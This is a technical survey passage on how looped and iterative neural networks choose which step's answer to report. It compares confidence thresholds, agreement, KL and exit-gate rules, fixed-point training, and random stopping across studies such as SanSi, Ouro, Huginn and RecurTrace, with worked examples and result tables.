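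Training at every loop, with a separate normalisation layer before each readout, largely removed the early errors. Using the first loop's answer then lowered accuracy by at most about half a point. With 100,000 people, each model still got about 35,000 questions wrong at the last loop. On these questions, the four-loop model's confidence never reached 0.99 at any loop, and the eight-loop model's did so on only seven. These results come from single runs on a memory task, and the runs changed the training signal and the readouts together. They suggest that early confidences are safe to compare only if training has covered the early loops. On this task, such training also leaves little to gain from the rule, since the first answer is nearly as accurate as the last.

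### Correctness in the internal states

A network's internal states may contain information about correctness that its output probabilities don't. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers trained on those states. The model was a 2.6-billion-weight version of Ouro that writes out its reasoning before answering.

On synthetic logic questions, Kirin's probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. It used the states from all four loops up to the 48th token of the response, and only for responses that did not yet contain an answer. The model's confidence in the tokens it had written gave an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance.

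The comparison partly reflects the difficulty of the questions. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin combined token confidence with facts such as the length of the required proof. This combination had an AUROC of 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining all of these signals gave 0.734, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true improvement could be zero.

Comparing right and wrong responses to the same question removes this difference in difficulty. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and the facts about the question. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the question and the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so the information was also available in the text. The within-question results on school mathematics problems (53%) and on another Ouro model (57%) were too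 uncertain to distinguish from chance.

These tests compare separate responses, not the loops of one computation. In another experiment, Kirin trained probes at different loops to rank finished answers by quality. At the eighth layer, the answer the probe ranked first was among the best in 40% of groups at loop 1, 56% at loop 2 and 63% at loop 3. Chance was 28%, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33–42%, so the result at loop 1 is weak.

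A probe trained at loop 4 worked nearly as well at loop 1 as a probe trained at loop 1. A single probe might therefore be able to score every loop. But choosing a loop by those scores requires them to be comparable between loops, which Kirin did not test.

Kirin's attempts to use the probes to improve the model's answers all failed, including one that gave extra loops to questions the probe marked as hard. Using the probe to choose among finished answers worked better than chance, but simple features such as length and token confidence did about as well.

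### Confidence during written reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning can also produce intermediate answers, after stretches of text rather than loops. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini et al., 2026) found that correct reasoning often reaches a confident answer early, while incorrect reasoning tends to run long and has less reliable confidence. Its stopping method, CoDE-Stop, uses these patterns to cut the number of tokens by 25–50% compared with full-length reasoning. But *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that CoDE-Stop, like most such methods, failed most often by stopping too early. In an extreme case from *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), stopping at the first three consecutive answers that agreed and had high confidence gave 50.5% accuracy, compared with 90.7% when the same reasoning ran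 to the end. Late confidence can mislead too. In *GLOBE* (2026), average confidence stayed near 0.80 after 800 tokens, but the share of right answers among those that passed a confidence test fell from 78% to 45%. Part of that fall may come from harder questions, which tend to need longer reasoning.

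## Answers that decay or settle wrongly as the steps continue

As an iterative network runs, its internal state can settle on an answer or keep moving. If it settles, the output probabilities settle too and confidence levels off, whether the answer is right or wrong. If it keeps moving, confidence can rise, fall or stay flat for many steps before the answer changes.

### When an answer can no longer change

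Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, proved a condition under which further steps cannot change the answer. It uses three distances:

δ(t) = the distance from h(t) to h(t+1)

R(t) = δ(t) + δ(t+1) + δ(t+2) + ...

m(t) = the distance from h(t) to the nearest state with a different answer

R(t) is the length of the path the state still has to travel, and m(t) is its margin. If R(t) < m(t), every later step gives the same answer as step t.

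For the proof, let s be any later step. The straight-line distance from h(t) to h(s) is no more than the length of the path between them, which is at most R(t). So h(s) is closer to h(t) than any state with a different answer is, and must have the same answer as h(t).

A finite run shows only past movements, so using the result requires an assumption about future ones. Suppose each movement is at most γ times the one before, with γ below 1. Then

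R(t) ≤ δ(t) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the remaining path is at most ten times as long as the next movement. At this rate, halving the margin delays the guarantee by about seven steps.

The proof doesn't use the correct answer, so it guarantees stability but not correctness. Viakhirev and colleagues point out that a state can have a large margin around it and still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

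### A wrong answer with growing confidence

Take a network whose state is a single number h. The readout gives "yes" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), so the answer is "yes" above zero and "no" below it. On one problem the correct answer is "no", the state starts at −4, and the update is

h(t+1) = 0.5 × h(t) + 1.5

| Step | State | Answer | Confidence | Distance to boundary | Remaining path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
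| 1 | −0.50 | "no", right | 0.62 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | "yes", wrong | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.13 | "yes", wrong | 0.89 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2.56 | "yes", wrong | 0.93 | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.78 | "yes", wrong | 0.94 | 2.78 | 0.22 |

The state halves its distance to 3 at every step. From step 3 on, the distance it has left to travel is too short to reach the boundary, so the answer stays wrong. Confidence keeps rising towards 0.95, so the highest-confidence rule always reports the last step. The right answer at step 1 had a confidence of only 0.62.

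If the correct answer were "yes", the run would be a success, but every number in the table would be the same, so confidence cannot be used to tell the two cases apart.

Once an answer is permanent, only a more confident earlier step can make the rule report a different one.

Trained networks also settle on wrong answers. Viakhirev and colleagues trained a Sudoku network with a component that combines information along rows, columns and boxes. When they removed this component, the network's state settled more strongly than in any other version that they tried, but the network solved no puzzles.

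Settling is still some evidence of a right answer. A simple classifier separated right from wrong Sudoku answers with an AUROC of 0.80, using five measures of the state's path, such as its length and how far it had settled. Because the AUROC compares answers to different puzzles, part of the separation may come from easy puzzles settling sooner.

### States that keep moving

An answer that has stayed the same for many steps can still change. Suppose the correct answer is now "yes", the state starts at 5.05, and each step subtracts 0.1. The answer is right for 50 steps and wrong from step 51. Confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.51, then rises again as the state moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. The highest-confidence rule keeps step 1's right answer until step 101, when the wrong answer's confidence exceeds that of every earlier answer.

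Even movements that shrink towards zero may not be enough to keep the answer from changing. If the movements are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total distance grows without limit. A state that starts 10 away from the boundary between two answers and moves straight towards it crosses on the 12,367th step, when it moves by less than 0.0001.

Viakhirev and colleagues tracked the states behind 2,585 tokens in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights, and found that none of the states settled, although the answers had stopped changing. On short questions about carrying in addition, Huginn was right 69% of the time after eight loops. After 32 or more loops, it was never right and gave the same wrong token to every question.

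They also sorted smaller trained networks by how the difference between two nearby states changes as the steps repeat. The difference shrinks in settling networks, grows in drifting networks, and does neither in marginal networks, such as the example that subtracts 0.1. Among 164 networks that had learned their tasks, none of the 17 settling ones lost more than 0.4 points of accuracy between their best number of steps and step 128. Of the marginal networks, 30% lost more than 10 points, as did 22% of the drifting ones, and the worst lost 98.

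### Recall and the progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent overthinking. One was recall, which feeds the problem back into the network at every step.

Their other change, the progressive loss, discourages the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular step number. For each batch of training problems, they draw two random numbers, n and k, that add up to at most 30. The network runs n steps, treats the result as a new starting state, and runs k more. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error at the end, but only through their effect on the last k steps. The total loss is

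L = (1 − α) × (loss after 30 steps) + α × (loss after n + k steps)

The weight α was 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. The table shows the best accuracy at any number of steps:

| Network | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 94.6% | 0% | 85.6% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive loss only | 97.7% | 11.3% | 86.1% | 0% | 82.3% |
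| Recall only | 99.97% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both | 99.96% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

These averages leave out networks that solved less than 99% of their training problems, which excluded about half of the chess networks.

Recall accounted for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. On the 48-bit strings and 13 × 13 mazes, the accuracy of networks without recall peaked after 27 to 42 steps and then declined, while the accuracy of those with recall stayed level. On chess, networks with only one of the two changes still lost accuracy after about 70 steps, so both were needed.

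Bansal and colleagues also disturbed the state by running a network on one maze for 50 steps, then replacing its state with one from a different maze. Without recall, the network never recovered the solution to the first maze. With recall, it recovered 97% of the solutions, and with both changes it recovered all of them.

The state also changed less with each step in networks with recall, and more with each step in those without it. Bansal and colleagues concluded that their networks approach a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, and therefore need no stopping rule. Because of this convergence, which they observed but did not prove, they could report the last step, and the choice of step mattered much less for their networks than for the 2021 ones.

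### Networks that have to converge

Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, built the convergence into the network. They limit the update so that, for any two states a and b and the same problem x,

distance between F(a, x) and F(b, x) ≤ K × distance between a and b

K is called a Lipschitz constant, and here it is less than 1, so each step brings any two states closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, each problem then has exactly one fixed point, which the network approaches from every starting state.

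To get this property, Bear and colleagues rescale the weights of each layer in the update so that the layer cannot enlarge the difference between any two states. They also replace the usual sum of a layer's input and output with a weighted average. The recall connection needs no such limit because it adds the same amount to both states, which leaves their difference unchanged.

The constant K can serve as γ in the stabilization result, since each movement is at most K times as long as the one before. Bear and colleagues keep K close to 1 because information needs many steps to travel across a large problem. With K this high, the guarantee takes effect slowly. At K = 0.99, the remaining path could be 100 times as long as the next movement.

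They trained 30 networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. With the constraint, 28 of the 30 solved more than 90% of the strings, compared with 2 of 30 networks that had only recall and the progressive loss. All these networks had 32 channels (numbers per position in the state), while Bansal and colleagues' recall networks had 400. The constraint therefore made small networks much more reliable, but large ones could already do well without it.

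On chess, Bear and colleagues' method was about as accurate as recall networks. Convergence does not help if the network converges to the wrong move. Training on 9 × 9 mazes often produced trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so Bear and colleagues trained on 17 × 17 mazes instead.

A single fixed point also limits what selection can do. In C-voting, for example, all the runs would end with the same answer if they continued long enough.

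### Training the state to stop moving

A less restrictive remedy is to penalise movement during training. Viakhirev and colleagues call this the fixed-point objective:

L = loss on the answer + w × δ(T − 1)

T is the last training step, here 16, so δ(T − 1) is the distance the state moves in that step. The main experiments used w = 0.05.

A Sudoku network trained on 800 puzzles at each of three difficulty levels, with 20% to 50% of the cells blank, and was tested on puzzles with more blanks. Most of the harder puzzles have several solutions, and any valid one counted as right. On the first harder level, the network solved 19% of the puzzles after 16 steps and 34% at the number of steps that worked best. Without the objective, it solved at most 3%.

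The objective had different effects on two other tasks, reachability and addition. In reachability, the network has to mark every point in a small graph that can be reached from a given start. The addition task uses 32-bit numbers, and its harder problems have longer runs of carries.

| Task | Best accuracy, without | Best accuracy, with | Largest loss by step 128, without | Largest loss by step 128, with |
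|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 3% | 34% | 4 points | 0 |
| Reachability | 97% | 92% | 37 points | 0 |
| Addition | 12% | 88% | 91 points | 0 |

Best accuracy is measured on the first harder level, at the number of steps that scored highest on the test problems. The loss is for the level where accuracy fell most. The addition row is for a simpler network than the other two rows.

On Sudoku and addition, the objective made the network find answers it otherwise missed. On reachability, the network without the objective had the higher peak but lost many of its answers as the run continued. Choosing the step well might therefore have done better than the objective on that task, but Viakhirev and colleagues did not test the highest-confidence rule.

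The weight w also matters. At 0.01, results on Sudoku were similar to those at 0.05. At 0.2, the network solved only 5–16% of the harder puzzles. At 1.0, it solved every training puzzle and none of the harder ones, because its state settled too strongly.

In a further test, Viakhirev and colleagues penalised changes in the output during training, but not changes in the state. The Sudoku network then solved none of the harder puzzles. On reachability, the penalty did not keep the output stable. Accuracy first reached 91–95%, but on the worst level the network lost practically all its right answers by step 128.

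### Random stopping during training

Kuo and colleagues varied the number of loops used in training. In one version, a problem of length n always gets n loops. In another, it gets a random number between n − 5 and n + 5, capped at 20. In a third, a small added layer learns a probability for each number of loops. Training samples a number of loops from these probabilities and rewards the layer when the loss after that many loops is low.

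The next table gives results for the addition task described earlier and for copying a sequence, both on problems longer than those in training. Under "Rule used", the reported answer comes from loop 20 in each task's first row, loop n in the next two rows, and the loop with the highest learned probability in the last row.

| Task | Loops in training | Oracle accuracy | Accuracy of the rule used | Gap in points |
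|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 16.4 |
| | n | 22.1% | 14.3% | 7.8 |
| | random, near n | 30.9% | 29.6% | 1.3 |
| | learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 5.8 |
| Copying | 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% | 29.3 |
| | n | 68.7% | 43.8% | 24.9 |
| | random, near n | 55.9% | 54.4% | 1.5 |
| | learned | 43.2% | 41.3% | 1.9 |

Random stopping almost eliminates the gap on both tasks, so even a perfect version of the highest-confidence rule would gain less than two points.

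A small gap does not mean high accuracy. On copying, the learned schedule has a gap of only 1.9 points but the lowest oracle accuracy of the four. Kuo and colleagues conclude that training can stabilise a poor computation. On addition, the learned schedule has a larger gap than random stopping, but its accuracy is almost ten points higher.

A related experiment tests whether networks keep an answer after finding it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, gave looped networks a table of rules and a sequence of 32 symbols. Each symbol changes the state of a simple machine according to the table, and the network has to give the machine's final state and output. Networks trained only on the final position, with one loop per symbol, were right every time at loop 32, 61% of the time at loop 33, and 22% of the time at loop 64.

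Training on one randomly chosen position per example, instead of always the last, raised accuracy at loop 64 to 99.8%. Random stopping also helped. Networks that stopped at random between zero and eight loops after the last symbol kept 86% accuracy at loop 64, compared with 30% for networks that always stopped four loops after it.

Zhou and colleagues also adapted the progressive loss to this task, and only one of three networks learned it. When they kept the same random stopping points but let training adjust the effect of every loop, all three learned the task and accuracy at loop 64 was 97.9%. In this setting, the benefit came from varying the stopping point, and ignoring the first n steps did harm. Bansal and colleagues used a different network and different tasks, so the result may not apply to their mazes and strings.

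Their other experiments show why storing an output is safer than freezing the state that produced it. When they froze the state at each position as soon as its answer appeared, accuracy fell from 100% to about 5%, even in networks that kept their answers well. Freezing it four loops later did no harm. A released maze network trained to avoid overthinking likewise solved none of 32 mazes with the early freeze and all of them with the later one. The highest-confidence rule avoids this problem because it copies the output and lets the state keep updating.

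### Problems that need more steps than those in training

None of these remedies ensures that a network can solve much harder problems. Gan and colleagues tested this with SanSi on two tasks in which they could set the number of reasoning steps. One was the liar chains. In the other, five people swap objects in pairs, and the question is who ends up with a particular object. They trained on problems that need up to eight steps and tested on problems that need up to 16.

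| Reasoning steps needed | Liar chains, loop 1 | Liar chains, loop 8 | Object swaps, loop 1 | Object swaps, loop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.0% | 100% | 46.4% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 90.6% | 30.8% | 75.3% |
| 12 | 50.6% | 73.9% | 36.7% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 49.2% | 60.3% | 32.5% | 50.8% |

Guessing would give 50% on liar chains and 20% on object swaps.

Confidence fell less than accuracy. On 16-step liar chains, SanSi was right 60.3% of the time with an average confidence of 0.73. On object swaps that needed 9 to 16 steps, its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the training run. A cutoff of 0.8 would probably still let through many of these wrong answers.

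Such overconfidence also occurs without looping. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model with three times as many weights, had nearly the same confidence in its wrong answers on object swaps. On liar chains longer than eight steps, however, its accuracy was at chance and its average confidence was appropriately low, at 0.54.

Going from 8 to 16 loops barely changed average accuracy on problems of 9 to 16 steps, which went from 72.6% to 72.7% on liar chains and from 63.7% to 64.0% on object swaps. On the 16-step liar chains, the answer reached its final value at loop 4.2 on average, so many of these runs settled on a wrong answer within the trained loops.

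On the main test, SanSi got worse when it ran past its eight trained loops. Of its answers to answerable questions, 5.1% went from right to wrong between loop 8 and loop 16, and 3.3% went from wrong to right. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.093 to 0.105 over the same loops. The extra loops all used the readout trained for loop 8, which may have contributed to the decline.

### Which errors a better choice can repair

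Choosing a different step can repair an error only if some step gave the right answer. Of the questions with a single correct option that SanSi got wrong at loop 8, it got 60.9% wrong at every loop and 39.1% right at at least one earlier loop.

Training can sometimes recover lost answers without the need to choose a step. Viakhirev and colleagues added a small set of trained weights to Huginn to keep the model's state after 16 to 128 loops close to the original model's state after eight. On a task that asks the model to copy a digit, accuracy after 128 loops rose from 0% to 100%. But the repaired model did not do better than the original at its best number of loops on any task, so the repair, like a good selection rule, only preserved answers that the model could already find.

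A right answer at some step can also be luck, especially when there are few options. SanSi's accuracy on 16-step liar chains was 49.2% at loop 1 and 60.3% at loop 8, and 52% of its answers differed between those loops. With only two options, each changed answer was right at exactly one of them. The share of questions answered correctly at loop 1, loop 8 or both was therefore

(49.2 + 60.3 + 52) / 2 ≈ 81%

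Oracle accuracy over all eight loops must be at least this high, which implies that better selection could add more than 20 points, though on a task like this it greatly exaggerates what selection can recover. Accuracy at loop 1 was no better than guessing, so its right answers are unlikely to have had higher confidence than its wrong ones. Oracle accuracy is a much better guide for a Sudoku or a large maze, where a network has almost no chance of guessing the whole solution.

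## Other ways to pick a step, and how they compare

Most alternatives to the highest-confidence rule check the outputs as they appear and stop at the first step that meets a condition, so they never compare that step with later ones.

### Five rules on one run

The simplest alternative is a fixed step. The user runs the network on held-out problems (labelled problems not used in training), finds the step with the highest accuracy, and reports the output from that step for every new problem.

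The other four rules stop at the first step t that meets these conditions:

- threshold rule: c(t) ≥ θ
- agreement rule: the last m steps, up to and including t, all give the same answer
- KL rule: KL(t) < ε
- gate rule: S(t) ≥ q

KL(t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of two successive steps. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed:

KL(t) = Σ p_k(t) × ln(p_k(t) / p_k(t−1)), summed over the options k

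The gate rule needs an exit gate, which outputs λ(t), the probability of stopping at step t if the run has not stopped before. The probability of having stopped by step t is then

S(t) = 1 − (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × ... × (1 − λ(t))

At the last step, S is set to 1. The next table shows an invented run with three options, of which B is right.

| Step | A | B | C | Confidence | KL(t) | λ(t) | S(t) |
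|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.171 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.168 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.608 | – | 1.00 |

The highest-confidence rule runs all six steps and reports B from step 5, which is right. The result for each of the other rules depends on its setting:

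| Rule | Lenient setting | Middle setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 2: wrong | 4: right | 6: wrong |
| Threshold | θ = 0.65: step 1, wrong | θ = 0.80: step 4, right | θ = 0.90: step 6, wrong |
| Agreement | m = 2: step 2, wrong | m = 3: step 5, right | m = 4: step 6, wrong |
| KL | ε = 0.02: step 2, wrong | ε = 0.01: step 5, right | ε = 0.001: step 6, wrong |
| Gate | q = 0.25: step 2, wrong | q = 0.5: step 3, right | q = 0.9: step 6, wrong |

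With the lenient settings, the program stops while A is still the network's top answer. No step before the last meets the strict settings, so the program reports step 6, where the network's answer is no longer right. Reporting the last step is the usual fallback, but a program that has kept the most confident output could report that instead. Here, that would correct all four of the strict stopping rules' errors.

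### Where the rules come from

These rules are older than looped language models. In 2016, Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time (ACT), in which a network adds up trained halting scores and stops when the total is close to 1. Training penalises extra steps. PABEE, published in 2020, applied the agreement rule to language models with a readout at each layer. PonderNet (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) trained a probability of stopping at each step and pulled these probabilities towards a pattern chosen in advance. CALM, published in 2022, applied confidence thresholds separately to each token a language model generates.

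Gan and colleagues trace the KL rule for looped models to the developers of Huginn, and Le and colleagues trace Ouro's gate rule to PALBERT, a 2022 language model.

### The rules on SanSi

Gan and colleagues simulated all four stopping rules on the probabilities they stored from SanSi's eight loops. For the gate rule, they used the exit gate that came with Ouro, without training it further.

The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the accuracy of a fixed budget with the same average number of loops. For example, an average of 3.73 loops means running four loops on a random 73% of the questions and three on the rest.

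| Rule | Setting | Average loops | Accuracy | Fixed budget, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.80 | 3.73 | 69.5% | 71.3% |
| | 0.90 | 4.81 | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| | 0.99 | 6.84 | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Agreement | 2 loops | 2.39 | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| | 3 loops | 3.65 | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| | 4 loops | 4.79 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| KL | 0.05 | 2.99 | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| | 0.005 | 4.40 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
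| Gate | 0.1 | 3.14 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| | 0.3 | 3.84 | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| | 0.5 | 4.51 | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The threshold rule is the weakest. With a threshold of 0.90, it scores 70.9% using an average of 4.8 loops, while a fixed budget of four loops on every question scores 71.6%. The gate is the best, but its lead over a fixed budget is at most about 0.7 points. Gan and colleagues conclude that the agreement rule never beats a fixed budget, but in this report's calculation it is slightly ahead at two loops and about level at the other settings.

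Much of this is because SanSi makes nearly all its gains in the first four loops, so stopping after one loop is risky and running eight instead of four gains almost nothing. If a random half of the questions stopped after one loop and the rest after eight, accuracy would be 65.2% with an average of 4.5 loops. A rule that spreads its stops this widely has to identify very accurately which questions can stop early.

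The threshold rule stops at widely varying loops because confidence varies so much between questions. The gate's stopping point varies little. At q = 0.5, it never stops before loop 3, and it stops 86.5% of questions at loop 4 or 5. It gives somewhat more loops to harder questions, averaging 4.2 for questions whose answer never changes and 5.1 for those whose answer becomes final at loop 4.

On the two tasks with a known number of reasoning steps, the gate's stopping point varies much more. On liar chains it stops after an average of 3.6 loops when the chain has one step, 6.5 when it has eight, and 7.7 when it has sixteen. The gate carries over surprisingly well to a model with eight loops, given that it was trained in Ouro, which used only four.

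The rules save computation, but none recovers many of the answers that SanSi gets right at one loop and wrong at a later one. The best accuracy for any rule at any setting is 72.2%, from the gate at q = 0.8, compared with 72.0% at loop 8. This gain of 0.2 points is a small part of the gap to oracle accuracy.

The highest-confidence rule may not do as badly as the threshold rule. At a threshold of 0.99, accuracy is the same as at loop 8, so the loss at 0.90 comes from questions where the first answer with confidence above 0.90 has confidence below 0.99. The threshold rule reports that answer, but the highest-confidence rule would replace it if a later loop were more confident.

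### Separating the network from the rule

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, reach a more favourable view of confidence. They point out that stopping early can work badly either because the network gives poor answers at the early loops or because the rule chooses badly among good ones. They test the rule separately from the network's sequence of internal states, which they call its trajectory.

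An exit gate normally affects both, because training also uses its probabilities to weight the losses. Let s(t) be the probability that the gate stops exactly at loop t, and ℓ(t) the loss on the answer at that loop. The usual training loss is

L = Σ s(t) × ℓ(t) + β × KL(s, π)

The KL term pulls the gate towards a pattern π chosen in advance, and β sets how strongly. If the gate gives loop 2 a probability of 0.9 on some problem, that loop's loss gets nine times the weight of the other loops' losses combined. The other loops get little training on that problem, so their answers may stay poor.

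To remove this effect, Popescu and colleagues trained networks without a gate and gave each loop a fixed weight:

L = Σ π(t) × ℓ(t)

In one version, all six loops had equal weight. In another, early loops counted more, with weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17 (the last is the remainder). Simple stopping rules were added after training, so they could not influence the network.

The task was arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts, with up to ten operations per problem. The table shows the average number of loops needed to reach a given accuracy:

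| Loss weights | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | fixed loop | 4.50 | 6.00 | not reached |
| Equal | confidence threshold | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Higher for early loops | fixed loop | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Higher for early loops | confidence threshold | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Set by a one-layer gate | gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Set by a two-layer gate | gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

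Training pulled both gates towards the same early loops that the fixed weights favoured. Two other measures of confidence, entropy and the gap between the two highest logits, gave nearly the same results as the top probability.

Each row should average three networks, but three whole numbers cannot average 2.50 or 4.50. The rows for a fixed loop therefore seem to average only two networks, probably because the third missed the target. The large gap between the rules is still clear, but small differences in this table mean little.

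Much of the gates' disadvantage comes from the networks they were trained with. In one pair of networks that Popescu and colleagues timed, the one with fixed weights solved every problem at loop 6, while the one trained with a gate solved only 76.1%. A better stopping rule could not have made the gated network's last answers as accurate as the other network's.

Popescu and colleagues also tested the gates on their own by freezing the trained networks and fitting new gates to their states. On a network trained with fixed weights, the new gates stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy, and the simple rules did about as well. On networks trained with a gate, the new gates did no better than the original ones. A gate can therefore be a good stopping rule even when training a network together with one produces poor answers.

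The harm did not appear on a simpler task, in which networks had to determine whether a string of up to 40 bits has an odd number of ones. Every kind of network reached about 99% accuracy. Confidence thresholds needed 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average, and the gates needed 1.4 to 2.4.

Giving early loops too much weight can also reduce accuracy. When the first loop had a weight of 0.5 or 0.7, the later loops got worse, and there was a drop in the highest accuracy any rule for picking a loop could reach.

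### The same comparison on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues also tested two released Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on six question sets. They could not change the training, so these results compare only the rules. For each model and question set, they used validation data to find the best alternative to Ouro's gate.

The alternative was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve comparisons, less accurate in six and equal in one. On average, the gate scored 69.2% with 3.27 loops, and the alternatives scored 68.9% with 3.21. The alternatives led by at most 0.3 points, and the gate by at most 1.8.

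Only four of the twelve alternatives used confidence. The other eight stopped when the internal state changed little from one loop to the next. The Ouro results are therefore weaker evidence for using confidence than the arithmetic results are, but they show that Ouro's gate has no clear advantage over simple rules.

On the Ouro Thinking models, confidence rules did better. They gave the best result in five of the twelve comparisons, the gate in four, and rules based on changes in the state in three. All the Ouro results come from single runs, and many of the differences are small.

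### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. SanSi's training gives every loop the same weight, like the equal-weight networks of Popescu and colleagues, and leaves Ouro's gate frozen. The gate's good result on SanSi therefore matches the experiment in which gates worked well on networks trained with fixed weights, and is consistent with the finding that training with a gate can damage a network.

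The results do conflict on the threshold rule, which easily beats a fixed number of loops on modular arithmetic but does worse than a fixed number on SanSi. The most likely reason is that the arithmetic networks eventually solve almost every problem, while SanSi never finds the right answer to one in six answerable questions.

Suppose that 80% of problems are solved with high confidence at loop 2. The table shows what happens if the other 20% are solved at loop 6, and what happens if the network never solves them and stays unsure for all eight loops:

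| The other 20% | Threshold rule | Fixed number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at loop 6 | 100% with 2.8 loops | 100% with 6 loops |
| Never solved | 80% with 3.2 loops | 80% with 2 loops |

In both cases, low confidence indicates which problems the network hasn't solved, but not whether more loops would solve them. If more loops wouldn't help, the threshold rule still uses the most computation on those problems.

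SanSi's confidence also rises on wrong answers, so some wrong answers pass the threshold. The arithmetic networks stay uncertain for more loops on problems with more operations, so a threshold gives those problems more loops.

The studies also chose thresholds differently, which can change which rule does best. Popescu and colleagues chose one for each model and question set on Ouro, from a grid of 51 values. Gan and colleagues applied each threshold to all 59 sources, although SanSi's overconfidence varies widely between sources. Ouro also has only four loops, so the rules have fewer chances to differ.

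Neither study tested the highest-confidence rule. The arithmetic results are encouraging for it because the network's early confident answers were nearly always right. But the network also kept those answers in later loops, so reporting the last loop would work just as well.

### Gates that stop after one loop

Gates added to an already trained model can fail more completely. In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) froze an ordinary language model with 1.7 billion weights and trained added components that let it repeat three of its middle layers. They compared stopping rules on 2,400 math word problems from MathQA.

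| Rule | Average loops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one loop | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Fixed, two loops | 2.00 | 54.7% |
| Fixed, eight loops | 8.00 | 53.6% |
| Fixed, sixteen loops | 16.00 | 47.5% |
| ACT | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| PonderNet | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Threshold on the top probability | 4.15 | 53.0% |
| Threshold on the gap between the top two options | 5.63 | 54.1% |
| RecurTrace, at least two loops | 2.04 | 56.9% |

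ACT and PonderNet always stopped after one loop. Both discourage long runs during training, and few questions benefited from extra loops, so the pressure to stop outweighed the gain from continuing. Making this pressure 100 times weaker made no difference. Both methods always stopped after two loops when Wang and colleagues forced them to run at least two. Wang and colleagues claim this only for gates added to a frozen model, not for ACT and PonderNet when the whole network trains with them.

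The threshold rules used two to three times as many loops as the best fixed number and were still less accurate, as on SanSi.

RecurTrace trains its gate to predict whether any later loop would reduce the loss on the answer by more than a set margin. This target avoids the weakness of confidence in the 80/20 example, because the gate should signal a stop on an unsolved problem that more loops cannot help. A gate trained instead to predict whether the current answer was wrong scored 55.7% with 2.1 loops. That gate's task is closer to that of the trained correctness heads on puzzle solvers.

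RecurTrace's gate mostly stopped after one loop until Wang and colleagues set a minimum of two. It then stopped at exactly two loops on 97.3% of questions. Only about 65 questions per training run went further, and they accounted for the whole gain over always using two loops. The extra loops corrected 56 wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Picking the best loop for each question would have given 61.0% accuracy, so the gate achieved about a third of the possible gain.

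RecurTrace beat the best fixed number of loops by 0.8 to 2.4 points on five other question sets, using a separate gate for each set and no minimum. A rule can therefore improve answers as well as save computation, but each gate had to be trained on labelled data from its task.

ACT can also stop too soon when it is trained together with the rest of the network. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested it on photographs, using networks built like the maze solvers of Schwarzschild and Bansal. One network stopped after three steps with a strong penalty on extra steps, and after about 18 with a penalty 2,500 times weaker. A closely related network still stopped after two steps with the weaker penalty.

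### A fixed step chosen without labels

Tran and colleagues propose a replacement for ACT that needs no labels for the test images. They train the network to name the object in a photograph and, at the same time, to identify which of four angles the program rotated the photograph by. Because the program applies the rotation itself, it can measure rotation accuracy at every step during testing. The program then reports the object names from the step where rotation accuracy is highest.

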